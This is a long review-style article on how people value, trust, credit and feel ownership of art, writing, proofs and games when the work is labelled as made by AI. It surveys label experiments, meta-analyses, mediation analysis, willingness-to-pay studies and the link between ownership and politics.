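# Public attitudes when achievements are credited to AI rather than people

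## What it means to credit an achievement to AI, and how attitudes to it are measured

Attitudes to achievements credited to AI are how people value, trust and lay claim to a painting, a proof, a medical discovery or a public work when they believe AI made it rather than a person. Psychologists study these attitudes mostly through experiments in which they show people one piece of work, tell some that a person made it and others that an AI did, and compare the answers. Most of the remaining evidence comes from surveys, auctions and public disputes. Far fewer researchers have asked whether people who feel an outcome is theirs also support the political changes that AI brings.

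On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. He wrote that he had found it "working with Claude", the company's chatbot. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) presented the proof as the work of a person helped by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) credited the chatbot in its headline, but its first sentence credited the researcher with using the chatbot to solve the problem. The public therefore saw the same proof credited to a person, to a person and an AI together, and to an AI. Twelve days later Anthropic credited a paper on another old problem to an internal Claude model and listed its researchers as readers and checkers,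 according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

### Four responses

People who hear of such a result respond in at least four ways, which studies often combine into a single score. *Value* is how good, beautiful or useful they find the outcome, or what they would pay for it. *Trust* is whether they would rely on it, or on whoever is responsible for it. *Credit* is whom they praise, and whom they would blame if it went wrong. *Felt ownership* is whether they feel it is "mine" or "ours". The same person may find the Riemann proof astonishing, want a second opinion on it, give the credit to Anthropic's engineers and feel no ownership of it.

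Studies do find different results for the four. In a study that *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises, Rae found that readers trusted a text's quality equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, yet judged a creator who had used AI to be less qualified and to have made less effort. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the writers' sense that the text was their own fell by 0.85 to 1 point on a 7-point scale, while ratings of its quality stayed broadly similar.

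### How a label experiment works

In a label experiment, researchers ask everyone to judge the same work but tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did. The usual result is an AI disclosure penalty, which is a fall in the work's rating, its price or people's trust in it when they learn that AI made it or helped to make it. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a straightforward experiment of this kind.

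One study used reader comments on 48 news articles. Some comments were soundly argued, and others contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a custom must be right because it is old. The researchers randomly assigned 505 American participants to five groups. Four groups saw a label that named the writer as a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and the fifth saw no label. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in taste, education and experience of AI. Since the groups also read the same comments, a difference between their average answers that is too large to be due to chance most likely comes from the label.

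Each participant rated 32 comments for logic on a 5-point scale, and afterwards rated the commenter. The researchers then checked whether participants had noticed the label. Of the 505 participants, 415 correctly identified the one they had seen, and the results for trust held among those 415. At the end, the researchers revealed that humans with AI assistance had written all of the comments.

Trust in the commenter averaged 3.69 under the human label, 2.93 under the AI label and 2.83 with no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised trust by almost 0.9 points, and the AI label did not lower it. The unlabelled group made it possible to distinguish a bonus for people from a penalty for AI, though it isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because participants who saw no label may have guessed that the commenter was an AI.

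The lower score for the AI label was also the more accurate one. Participants rated the logic of sound comments similarly under every label, but they gave fallacious comments 3.35 under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label. Those who thought they were reading a human were less critical of bad reasoning, so a lower rating for AI isn't always a sign of prejudice against it.

In the study, participants' trust in the commenter and their overall evaluation of the commenter correlated at 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the two questions measured nearly the same thing. The label hardly affected ratings of sound comments. How much the four responses differ depends a good deal on whether a question is about the work or its maker.

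Label experiments can only measure how people respond when the researcher tells them who made a work. Outside these experiments, people often have to guess, and they guess badly. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports a study in which respondents judged 24 human works and 26 AI-generated ones and formed their own view of who had made each.

### Effect sizes and mediators

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert the gap between two groups into an effect size. The commonest is *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. Take an invented example. Two groups rate the same picture on a 7-point scale. Those told that a person painted it average 4.8, those told that AI made it average 4.4, and the standard deviation in each group is 1.3. Then

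d = (4.8 − 4.4) / 1.3 ≈ 0.31.

Now pick one person at random from each group. If the label did nothing, the person from the "human" group would give the higher rating in 50 of 100 such pairs. With a *d* of 0.31 the figure is about 59, counting ties as half. It comes from a formula that Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, set out along with its assumptions:

probability = Φ(d / √2) ≈ Φ(0.22) ≈ 0.59,

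where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 is there because the gap between two people's answers varies more than one person's answer does. The formula takes for granted that answers follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups. Perugini and colleagues found in simulations that the probability becomes unreliable when this fails, while *d* itself holds up well.

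Fifty-nine in 100 is modestly above an even split. *How to Make Sense of Reliability?* repeats a well-known illustration in which the man is taller than the woman in 92 of 100 random pairs of young adults. By convention a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and gives the example of an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates with a *d* of only 0.1. A *d* of 0.31 for pictures might matter very little to one viewer but a good deal to a marketplace that sells millions of them. Some studies instead report the share of variation that a label explains, which was about 12% for the overall evaluation of the commenter in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

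An effect size measures how much the label changed people's responses, but doesn't explain why. To explain the change, researchers look for a mediator, a belief or feeling through which they think the cause acts. Perceived effort is an obvious candidate, since people may rate a picture lower because the AI label makes them think less work went into it. To test this, researchers also measure perceived effort and calculate how much of the label's effect remains after accounting for it. Schilke and Reimann, whose 13 experiments appear in the summary in *LLM or Human?*, found that disclosing AI use lowered trust, and attributed the drop to a loss of perceived legitimacy. Most such analyses have a weakness, which is that researchers randomly assign the label but usually not the mediator. If viewers who dislike a picture decide afterwards that it can't have taken much effort, the calculation would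 give much the same result.

### Ownership, authorship and money

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2003), in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, traced it to three motives: the wish to have an effect on the world, to have an identity and to have a place to dwell. It classically arises from controlling the thing, knowing it closely and investing oneself in it.

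AI can weaken any of these without affecting the others. Someone who types one line and accepts the first picture has decided little, knows little about how the picture was made and has spent only a few seconds on it. Alpoge's case is harder to judge. He described a back-and-forth with Claude, which suggests some control and a good deal of investment, but he also said he had not yet mastered all of the mathematics in the proof. Only he could report whether the proof feels like his own.

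Collective psychological ownership is the feeling, shared by a group such as a town, a profession or a nation, that something is "ours". *Antecedents and Consequences of Collective Psychological Ownership* tested whether control, knowledge and investment lead team members to feel this about their joint product. In *The Two Routes of Collective Psychological Ownership*, Nijs, Martinovic and Verkuyten (2022) asked 617 Dutch adults how far they agreed with statements such as "I think this country is owned by us, the Dutch". The answers correlated at 0.57 with how strongly people identified as Dutch and at 0.35 with their attachment to the place, so the three feelings are related but distinct. Attachment is the sense of belonging to a place rather than owning it. The review *Ours* (2025) observes that theory about collective ownership is still less developed than theory about individual ownership.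 It proposes to build on social identity theory, which starts from the fact that people think of themselves as members of groups as well as individuals.

Claiming authorship means publicly naming oneself as the maker, whether or not one feels that the work is one's own. A ghostwriter may feel that a book is entirely hers and never claim it, while a celebrity may claim a book without feeling that it is his. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) cites earlier work on writing with AI in which people with more influence over a text felt more ownership of it, although what they felt did not always match what they declared.

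A financial stake, finally, is a legal or economic share in an asset or its returns. Examples include the Clay Mathematics Institute's US$1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis and a household's share in a wind farm, whether or not anyone in the household feels that the turbines are theirs. Money and credit can also go to different people. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an algorithm, for $432,500. It told the public that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". According to *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), the whole sum went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image. Robbie Barrat, a young artist whose published code Obvious had apparently reused with light changes, got none of it.

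### What each kind of study can establish

Label experiments can establish that a few words about a work's origin change its rating, but only for the work, the words and the people in the study.

For questions of credit, researchers more often use vignette studies, in which people judge a short invented case whose details vary at random. Epstein and colleagues described the making of a picture in two ways, with the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself. Participants gave the human artist less responsibility and less money under the second description, and gave more of both to the technologist who had developed the algorithm. Vignettes can describe situations that researchers could not stage, and they are easy to repeat in different countries. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* presented its cases to 1,802 people and repeated the experiment in the United States, the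 United Kingdom, China and Singapore. The study was also preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which stops them from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards.

Participants in a vignette study only award hypothetical money to hypothetical people, and the results depend heavily on which cases are compared. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites a finding by Formosa and colleagues that people give a creator less credit as outside help increases, and that this does not depend entirely on whether the helper is a human or an AI. A vignette that compares an artist working alone with an artist using AI may therefore measure a reaction to help in general.

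To learn whether makers feel that a work is theirs, researchers have to let people make something, as Zhang and colleagues did, but this makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. Their participants wrote an email without AI, and a business proposal and a cover letter with it, so some of the fall in ownership may come from the kind of document. A second comparison in the study is cleaner because the researchers chose at random which half of the writers got suggestions tuned to a sample of their own style. Those writers felt more ownership than the others, by about 0.43 points.

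Real events can show what people do with their own money, but they usually lack a controlled comparison. The buyer of the AI portrait *Edmond de Belamy* paid more than 40 times Christie's first estimate of $10,000. That doesn't look like a penalty for AI, but Christie's was selling the portrait as the first of its kind at auction, and nobody offered the same image as an art student's work for comparison.

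Community comparisons contrast places or groups with different arrangements, for instance towns that own part of an energy project and towns that do not. They involve real stakes over years, but enthusiasts may be the ones who buy in, in which case support leads to ownership as much as it results from it. Of these methods, only polls can measure what a whole population thinks about a policy. On their own, polls establish only correlations, and their answers can shift with wording, as the tool and artist versions of Epstein and colleagues' vignette suggest.

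### The political question

Asking people to rate a picture can't show whether feeling that an outcome of AI is "mine" or "ours" predicts support for the changes AI brings or resistance to them. The raters did not make the picture, have no share in it and lose nothing whatever score they give. A voter deciding on a subsidy, a ban or a building site has to consider wages, taxes and neighbours, and may admire what AI produces while opposing the firms that run it.

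It is also uncertain whether a sense of ownership makes people more or less accepting of AI. Nijs and colleagues ran surveys about the Netherlands and a neighbourhood, and experiments about an imaginary local park. Feeling that the place was "ours" strengthened people's belief that only "we" may decide about it, which in turn made them want to keep outsiders out. It also made them feel more responsible for the place, and so more willing to volunteer or give money. It is only a guess that this carries over to AI, but if it does, attitudes would depend heavily on what people feel they own. Residents might defend an AI-designed park they regard as theirs, while illustrators who regard illustration as theirs might treat AI as the outsider.

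Research outside AI has directly tested the link between people's sense of ownership and their political attitudes. In *'This country is OURS'*, Nijs, Martinovic and colleagues (2020) measured both in 572 Dutch and 495 British participants. A sense of owning the country explained hostility to immigrants and to the European Union, and among the British these attitudes accounted for voting Leave in the 2016 Brexit referendum. A comparable study of AI would ask the same people whether an AI-made outcome feels like theirs and how they would vote on it. A better study would first randomly assign which participants get a say in making the outcome.

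## Experiments that change only the label on art and writing

A researcher can relabel a picture or a poem in seconds, and most people can judge either in a few minutes. There are now enough label experiments on art and creative writing to estimate the average AI disclosure penalty and how much it varies between studies.

### The average penalty for pictures

The widest survey of the evidence on pictures is a meta-analysis, a study that averages the results of many earlier ones. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, de Rooij (2025) looked for experiments from January 2017 to September 2024 that compared art labeled as AI-made with art labeled as human-made or not labeled at all. The search yielded 191 effect sizes, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), an article based partly on an interview with de Rooij.

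De Rooij grouped the effects by the part of the experience they concerned. The AI label had a small negative effect on basic perception, such as how colourful or vivid a picture looks (16 effect sizes from six studies), and on emotion and valuation, which covers liking, beauty and awe (94 from 27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on knowledge and meaning, which covers the intent, skill, creativity and profundity that viewers find in a work (49 from 26 studies). These three groups account for 159 of the 191 effects.

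The moderate effect is the easiest to defend as reasonable. Skill and intent belong to whoever made the picture, so it is relevant to learn that the maker was a program. A label carries no information about colour, so the effect on perception looks more like bias. But that finding rests on only six studies, and some viewers may rate a picture lower on everything once they dislike it. *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art*, East Carolina University's account of work done there, describes a similar split, in which participants responded to both types of art with similar emotion but thought the human pieces were worth more.

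Results varied widely around these averages. The penalty was much weaker among younger participants than among older ones. The AI label lowered ratings of meaning less for pictures of recognisable objects than for abstract pictures, but it lowered ratings of emotional connection more. Online experiments produced stronger evidence of bias than those in laboratories and galleries. Even after accounting for such factors, de Rooij found that the studies differed by more than chance would explain, and concluded that the bias is probably not a fixed part of how people look at art.

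De Rooij suggests that the age difference reflects a generational shift. It may, but people's views could also change as they get older, and studies from a period of less than eight years can't easily separate the two explanations.

A separate meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI labels found an average effect of *d* = −0.21, close to the conventional mark for a small effect. Individual effects ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, and the 95% range for a new effect was −1.20 to 0.78. Another experiment could therefore plausibly find a very large penalty for AI, no penalty or a sizeable bonus.

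The picture studies may make the penalty look bigger than it is, for two reasons. First, many of them presented AI as an artist working alone. De Rooij told Dolan that this does not reflect artistic practice and may provoke reactions with no clear counterpart outside the experiment. Second, if researchers who found no difference were less likely to publish, any average of the published studies will overstate the penalty. A long series of preregistered experiments by one team, with failures reported along with successes, is a useful check on this publication bias.

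### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reports a series of experiments that changed only the label on creative writing. For the pilot, the researchers had ChatGPT write factual and fictional pieces about the moon landing, the disappearance of the pilot Amelia Earhart and the *Mona Lisa*. They told some of their 1,383 American participants that ChatGPT had written the piece, and others that "an author" had. The two groups' ratings of quality, creativity and enjoyment did not differ significantly.

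The researchers then tested poems about regret, memory and impermanence on another 1,342 people. This time the AI label lowered all three ratings, with a *d* of about 0.14 for quality and enjoyment and 0.18 for creativity. Most of the drop seemed to come from poems in the first person. The researchers suggested that readers object when a machine writes as though it had lived a human life.

That was a sensible guess, but later experiments gave it little support. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, including the one on poems. The researchers had run them all by June 2024, and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* published them in 2026. On average the AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*,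 an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg teaches. A text that scored 5 out of 7 under a human label would then score about 4.7 under an AI label. The researchers left the pilot out of their average because it included factual writing, and they report similar results with it included.

The penalty was modest, but the researchers tried hard to remove it and could not.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | What happened to the penalty |
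|---|---|---|
| The text: first or third person, poem or prose, emotional tone, human or non-human characters | 13,099 | No consistent change |
| The task: judging the text as art, or for objective quality and coherence | 3,590 | No significant change |
| The picture of AI: articles about its abilities, facts about the model, a name and a gender | 6,006 | No consistent change |
| The question: separate scores for the text's good and bad qualities | 1,703 | The label lowered the text's appeal but did not produce mixed feelings |
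| The human role: AI as a person's tool, or a person writing with AI | 3,093 | About as large as for AI alone |

Some of these attempts seemed to work until the researchers repeated them. In one experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, as expected if readers mind AI writing about human life. The next experiment did not show that pattern. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait made the penalty larger in an experiment with 864 participants, but not in two repeats with 909 and 908. A team that stopped after one experiment could have published either result as a discovery, so the many findings on AI labels that rest on a single study call for caution.

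In the last experiment, the researchers addressed the suspicion that readers were reacting to mediocre prose by using five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. They told 1,572 readers that the author was an AI model, a participant in an earlier study, or a participant using an AI model. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the story's appeal by 0.393 points and the joint label by 0.390, so readers gave no extra credit for a person's involvement alongside AI. In two earlier experiments, it also made no clear difference whether the label described an AI tool that a human used or a human who used AI as a tool.

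However, readers may not always treat AI help as all or nothing. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) describes an experiment that told readers both the type and the amount of help. Ratings of essays and stories fell most clearly when AI had generated new content. When a label mentions only a participant "using an AI model", readers have to guess what the model did, and many may have assumed that it wrote the story. In the 2024 experiment, disclosure also often made readers disagree more about a text's quality, so a small average drop can include some people who barely react and others who react strongly.

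Perceived authenticity was the most consistent explanation for why the label lowers ratings. In every experiment where Raj and colleagues measured it, readers found the AI-labelled text less authentic, and once the researchers accounted for this, the rest of the label's effect was no longer statistically significant. Other measures, including perceived effort, also accounted for the penalty in some experiments. However, readers may have given lower ratings for both authenticity and effort because they disliked the text.

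Dolan (2026) points out in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the participants all came from Prolific, an online panel whose members tend to be fairly comfortable with technology. De Rooij found more bias in online studies, which suggests that the 6.2% might be smaller elsewhere. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by demographic group or by familiarity with AI, despite de Rooij's hopes for younger audiences.

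The experiments used older AI systems, and the label may mean something different to readers now. A reader who saw "ChatGPT" under a poem in 2023 probably expected less from it than a reader would in late 2026. A weak model can't by itself produce a gap between the two groups, since both read the same words, and the prize-winning stories show that good prose doesn't close the gap. The penalty persisted through the 15 months of the experiments, but they ended well before the current models appeared.

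### When AI and human work appear side by side

The penalty for an AI label can be larger when people compare AI-labelled work with human-labelled work. One research team ran six experiments with 2,965 people between 2017 and 2023. In the first, 119 people each rated 28 images. The researchers paired images of similar style and randomly labelled one in each pair as AI-made and the other as human-made. The AI label lowered ratings overall by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale. Ratings fell most for how expensive (0.45 points) and how skilful (0.30 points) the images seemed. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the images apart without the labels.

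The researchers reported this overall gap of 0.18 points as a *d* of 0.51. That sounds much larger because each participant saw both labels, so the calculation divided the average gap by the spread of the gaps from person to person. This spread was only about 0.36 points, since most people's ratings moved by a similar small amount. A study with two separate groups would divide by the spread of the ratings themselves. If that were one point, the same gap would give a *d* of 0.18. Effect sizes from the two designs therefore aren't directly comparable, though they often appear side by side.

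In the second experiment, each of the 415 participants saw only one version. One group rated 28 images with AI labels, another rated the same images without labels, and a third was told that the set was mixed. Participants still rated AI-labelled images as less skilful and less expensive than unlabelled ones, but the differences in colour and complexity were no longer significant. Most participants in the AI group (87%) also accepted the vast majority of the images as art. The researchers concluded that back-to-back comparison had inflated the first result. That is likely, since people who see "human" and "AI" labels alternate can easily guess the purpose of the study and compare each picture with the others. But the second experiment also replaced the human label with no label, which could also explain the change.

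In three further experiments, participants rated two paintings in a row. They rated a human-labelled second painting higher when the first was labelled as AI-made than when it was labelled as human-made. In one of these experiments, a representative sample of 709 Americans found the second painting more creative after seeing an AI-labelled one. The effect did not depend much on what they thought of AI in general.

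Part of what researchers call a penalty for AI is a tendency to rate human work more highly. Another set of experiments on visual art found bias mainly when AI and human work appeared together, and participants were rating the human work higher rather than the AI work lower. Nahar and colleagues' experiment on reader comments, which included an unlabelled group, suggested the same for trust. Most of Raj and colleagues' experiments compared an AI label with a human one and had no unlabelled group, so they can't show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them. If AI pictures make human ones look more creative, a gallery or website that shows both might help the human illustrators it features, provided buyers can tell which is which.

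In the sixth experiment, 527 people judged a painting by a human artist working with an AI program. They valued it less than a painting by a person alone and more than one by an AI alone. Raj and colleagues' readers, by contrast, had marked down joint work as much as AI work. The difference may be due to the medium or to the order of the task, since the joint painting always came second and participants could compare it with the first. They credited the artist with 37% of the creative labour in the joint work when the first painting was by a human, and 54% when it was by an AI.

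Participants in this experiment also valued an AI-labelled painting 62% lower in money than a human-labelled one, and estimated that it took 77% less time to make. However, they were guessing the price of an unfamiliar picture and had nothing to lose by guessing low. The researchers had also described the program as one that imagines and paints "entirely of its own accord", the kind of description de Rooij objects to.

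### When nobody has labelled the work

The people in *Beauty Is Human* who guessed the maker of each picture were taking a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. The 11,123 participants judged 50 pictures and then chose a favourite. Their median score was 60%.

People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while people with a different favourite judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for how human each picture looked to everyone, and for how readily each person answered "human", the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI favourites as for human ones. It was no smaller among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before, so the gap can't simply come from people recognising famous paintings.

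People may enjoy a picture more because they already think a person made it, in which case their belief has the same effect as a label. Or they may reason that a picture that moves them must have been made by a person. Participants named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so the order of the answers doesn't show which explanation is right, and some may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

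The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point for quality, on a 7-point scale, was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of a "human" guess. Yet readers rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 on average against 4.18 for the human poems, so a poem they rated highly was more likely to be by AI. Other participants were told in advance, correctly or not, who wrote the poems. A human label raised their ratings by 0.81 points compared with an AI label, far more than Raj and colleagues usually found. But the human label named a well-known poet, so the difference reflects the poet's fame as well as human authorship.

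The test also shows that people's general opinion of AI art may predict little about which pictures they like. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and most of those thought a person had made it. As a group, the people with the lowest opinion were slightly more accurate than everyone else at telling AI pictures from human ones. This suggests that a person can sincerely dislike AI art and still love a good deal of it when nobody says where it came from. If so, a reliable label would matter most for the pictures people like best, although nobody has yet tested this. The participants were readers of one blog, probably more interested in AI than most people, and the organiser had chosen good pictures and screened out those with obvious flaws.

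### What people pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI equivalent. The question was hypothetical, and the preference isn't universal. In an experiment with Chinese-style and Western-style paintings, whether a painting was credited to a person or to AI did not affect how much non-experts liked it or whether they intended to buy it. Only art experts gave lower ratings to the paintings credited to AI.

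Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared readers' opinions of a story with what they would give up to finish it. They asked GPT-4 to write a story in the style of Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. The researchers interrupted the story midway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to finish it, and how many minutes of typing work they would do. They then drew an amount at random, and readers who had offered at least that much gave up the amount drawn. Under this rule, readers gain nothing by understating how much they value the ending.

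The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, in line with other studies, but had almost no effect on how much money or work readers offered for the story. The average offers differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, and the two groups spent about the same time reading. Even the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so, although they rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower.

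That is good evidence, with some reservations, that a lower rating needn't mean a lower price. The estimates are still consistent with a fall in payment of up to 0.18 standard deviations. The story was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which may have made an AI author more interesting than usual. Everyone had also read half of it before naming a price, so they already knew whether they wanted the ending, and who wrote it may have mattered less to them than to someone choosing a book from a shelf.

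Raj and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind in one of their experiments. They offered 864 readers the chance to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the AI label did not significantly change how many accepted. This is weak support, because the basic AI label, which gave the AI no name or portrait, did not significantly lower the text's appeal in that experiment either.

In the most elaborate market so far, AI competed with people. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 simple computer games. Some participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others without human input. Buyers then stated, under the same kind of random-price rule, what they would pay to play a game for a minute or more instead of the plain version it started from.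 In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. Buyers offered more for games by game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals than for the amateurs' games, but less than for the AI's.

Telling buyers who had designed each game did not help the human designers. Across the studies, the AI's games led the human games by 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the designer and by 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help either. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they recalled them correctly for 92.8% of games. Without labels, they could not tell who had designed the games, and gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-made and the human games 58%.

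Conlon and Schwardmann reported no evidence of an intrinsic preference for human-made products. Their experiment tested that preference only indirectly, because no label described purely human work. In the first study, buyers learned that a game came from a participant "who worked with an AI" or from an AI on its own. Raj and colleagues' readers had treated those two descriptions almost identically, so there was little reason to expect much difference here. The estimate is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the labels could have cut the AI's lead by up to 6 or 7 cents, nearly all of it, without the studies detecting the change.

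Crowdfunding results are much less favorable to AI. In 2023 Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Researchers who treated the rule as a natural experiment found that projects involving AI then raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. Two other analyses, one of 41,073 projects and one of more than 63,000, also linked disclosure to worse results. These data cover real payments by more people than a laboratory study could include.

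These analyses compare different projects instead of changing only the label on the same one, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Many of the projects weren't art, and one analysis found a stronger penalty in technology. Backers also pay for something that does not exist yet, so they may take an AI disclosure as a warning about how much care the creator will take, whereas Abel and Johnson's readers had half the story in front of them. Labels plausibly matter more when buyers have little else to judge by, but researchers would have to vary both the label and the amount of information to find out.

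Payments of a few cents for a story or a game also reveal little about the price of a picture that someone will hang on a wall. Economists have registered plans for auctions that come closer. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned to auction human and AI artworks in a laboratory, after selecting images whose origin people can't guess. Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in a second registration titled *Valuing AI Art*, scheduled auctions of artworks and of mugs printed with poems for June and July 2026, telling only some bidders whether a person or an AI was responsible. Each participant bids in ten auctions, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so participants do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. Bids for an object to keep can also include what people would pay to own something made by a person, which payments for the end of a short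 story or a minute of a game can hardly measure.

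## Experiments on why the AI label lowers value

On average, an AI label lowers ratings of pictures, poems and stories by a modest amount, and researchers disagree about why. Some think people see less effort and less of a story in the work. Others point to a belief that creativity makes humans special, to a loss of awe, or to moral objections to how companies build AI. The disagreement matters outside art because the explanations lead to different predictions about which kinds of AI achievement people will mark down.

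### Effort and story

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) took 30 pictures from Artbreeder, a website that generates images with AI, and randomly labelled each one "human-created" or "AI-created" for each viewer. In the first study, 149 people rated the pictures on 5-point scales. They liked pictures labelled "human-created" slightly more (*d* = 0.17) and found them slightly more beautiful (0.22), but the label had a larger effect on how profound they found the pictures (0.47) and how much money they thought they were worth (0.61).

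In a second study, 148 people answered the same questions and five more, about how much effort and how much time the picture had taken, how much emotion it stirred, how personally meaningful it was, and how far they could imagine a story in it. Answers to all five were lower under the AI label. Perceived effort was also strongly linked to worth. Each extra point of effort went with 0.27 more points of worth, compared with 0.12 for each extra point on the story question.

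Under the AI label, liking was less strongly linked to effort but more strongly linked to story. An extra point of effort went with 0.23 points more liking under the human label but only 0.11 under the AI label, so effort seemed to count for about half as much when credited to a machine. An extra point of story went with 0.14 points more liking under the human label and 0.23 under the AI label. The story result fits poorly with the idea that people value human art for its story. However, the question was about a story that viewers could imagine in the picture, not the story of how somebody made it.

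The researchers measured perceived effort but did not vary it, so they couldn't show that it causes the penalty. An earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, which Bellaiche and colleagues describe, came closer to showing this. Viewers who watched videos of robots physically painting were less biased against computer-made art. The videos showed the work but also made the machine seem more like a person. Human likeness alone is probably not enough to reduce the bias, since giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait made no consistent difference to the readers Raj and colleagues tested. A 2025 review, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, still lists as an open question whether people would mind AI art less if they watched the process or knew how much time and effort it took.

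Conlon and Schwardmann's first study provides weak evidence against the effort explanation. Buyers had just designed computer games themselves, so they knew how much work it took, but they did not offer measurably more for human games when they knew who had designed them. The evidence is weak because there was little human effort to reward. Amateur designers wrote an average of 60 words of instructions per game, while the AI wrote 235.

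### What a mediation analysis leaves open

Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from mediation analysis, which splits the label's effect into a direct part and a part that runs through the mediator:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b).

Here *a* is how much the label changes the mediator, and *b* is how much the rating changes with the mediator when the label stays the same. Suppose an AI label lowers perceived effort by 0.8 points, and viewers who perceive one more point of effort give ratings 0.3 points higher. Then effort mediates 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points of the penalty. If the whole penalty is 0.30 points, researchers will report that effort accounts for 80% of it.

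Researchers randomly assign only the label, so its effect on perceived effort (*a*) is causal, but the link between perceived effort and liking (*b*) is only a correlation. People who dislike a picture could assume it took less effort, or resentment of AI companies could lower both ratings.

The second study by Bellaiche and colleagues shows that this arithmetic can be misleading. The human label raised profundity ratings by 0.37 points before the researchers accounted for viewers' answers about effort, time, emotion, meaning and story, and lowered them by 0.14 afterwards. The five answers appear to explain more than the whole penalty, probably because some of the questions overlap. In the first study, viewers had rated how "profound or meaningful" a picture was. In the second, the researchers used ratings of how "personally meaningful" a picture was to help explain how profound viewers found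 it.

To test whether low perceived effort causes people to value AI-labelled work less, researchers would have to vary perceived effort directly. Under both the AI and human labels, they could tell some viewers that a picture took two hours and others that it took sixty. They could also use process videos, time-tracking records or visible imperfections, which are among the cues that *Struggle Premium* set out to compare. If low perceived effort is the cause, the gap between the labels should shrink when the stated effort is the same. If the gap doesn't change, effort may still matter to people, but it isn't why they value AI work less. Sixty hours also suggests care and skill, so researchers would need to check which beliefs their wording had changed.

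*Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* reports two studies in which 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings. The researchers described each painting as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with a generator personalised to the artist. People gave the artist more credit for using the personalised generator than the standard one, but did not appreciate the painting any more. Other researchers, however, found a smaller penalty when they told people that the artist had trained the AI on a chosen set of images instead of just prompting it. A larger human contribution therefore seems to help in some cases, but it isn't yet clear which.

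### The belief that creativity is human

In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues argue that AI art threatens people's belief that humans are unique. In four experiments, 1,708 people compared two works, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. Dutch students compared pieces of music, and people in the UK compared paintings or posters. Hedrih (2023) reports in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* that participants in all four experiments felt less awe at the work labelled as AI-made. In the last experiment, they also found that work less creative and were less likely to want to buy it.

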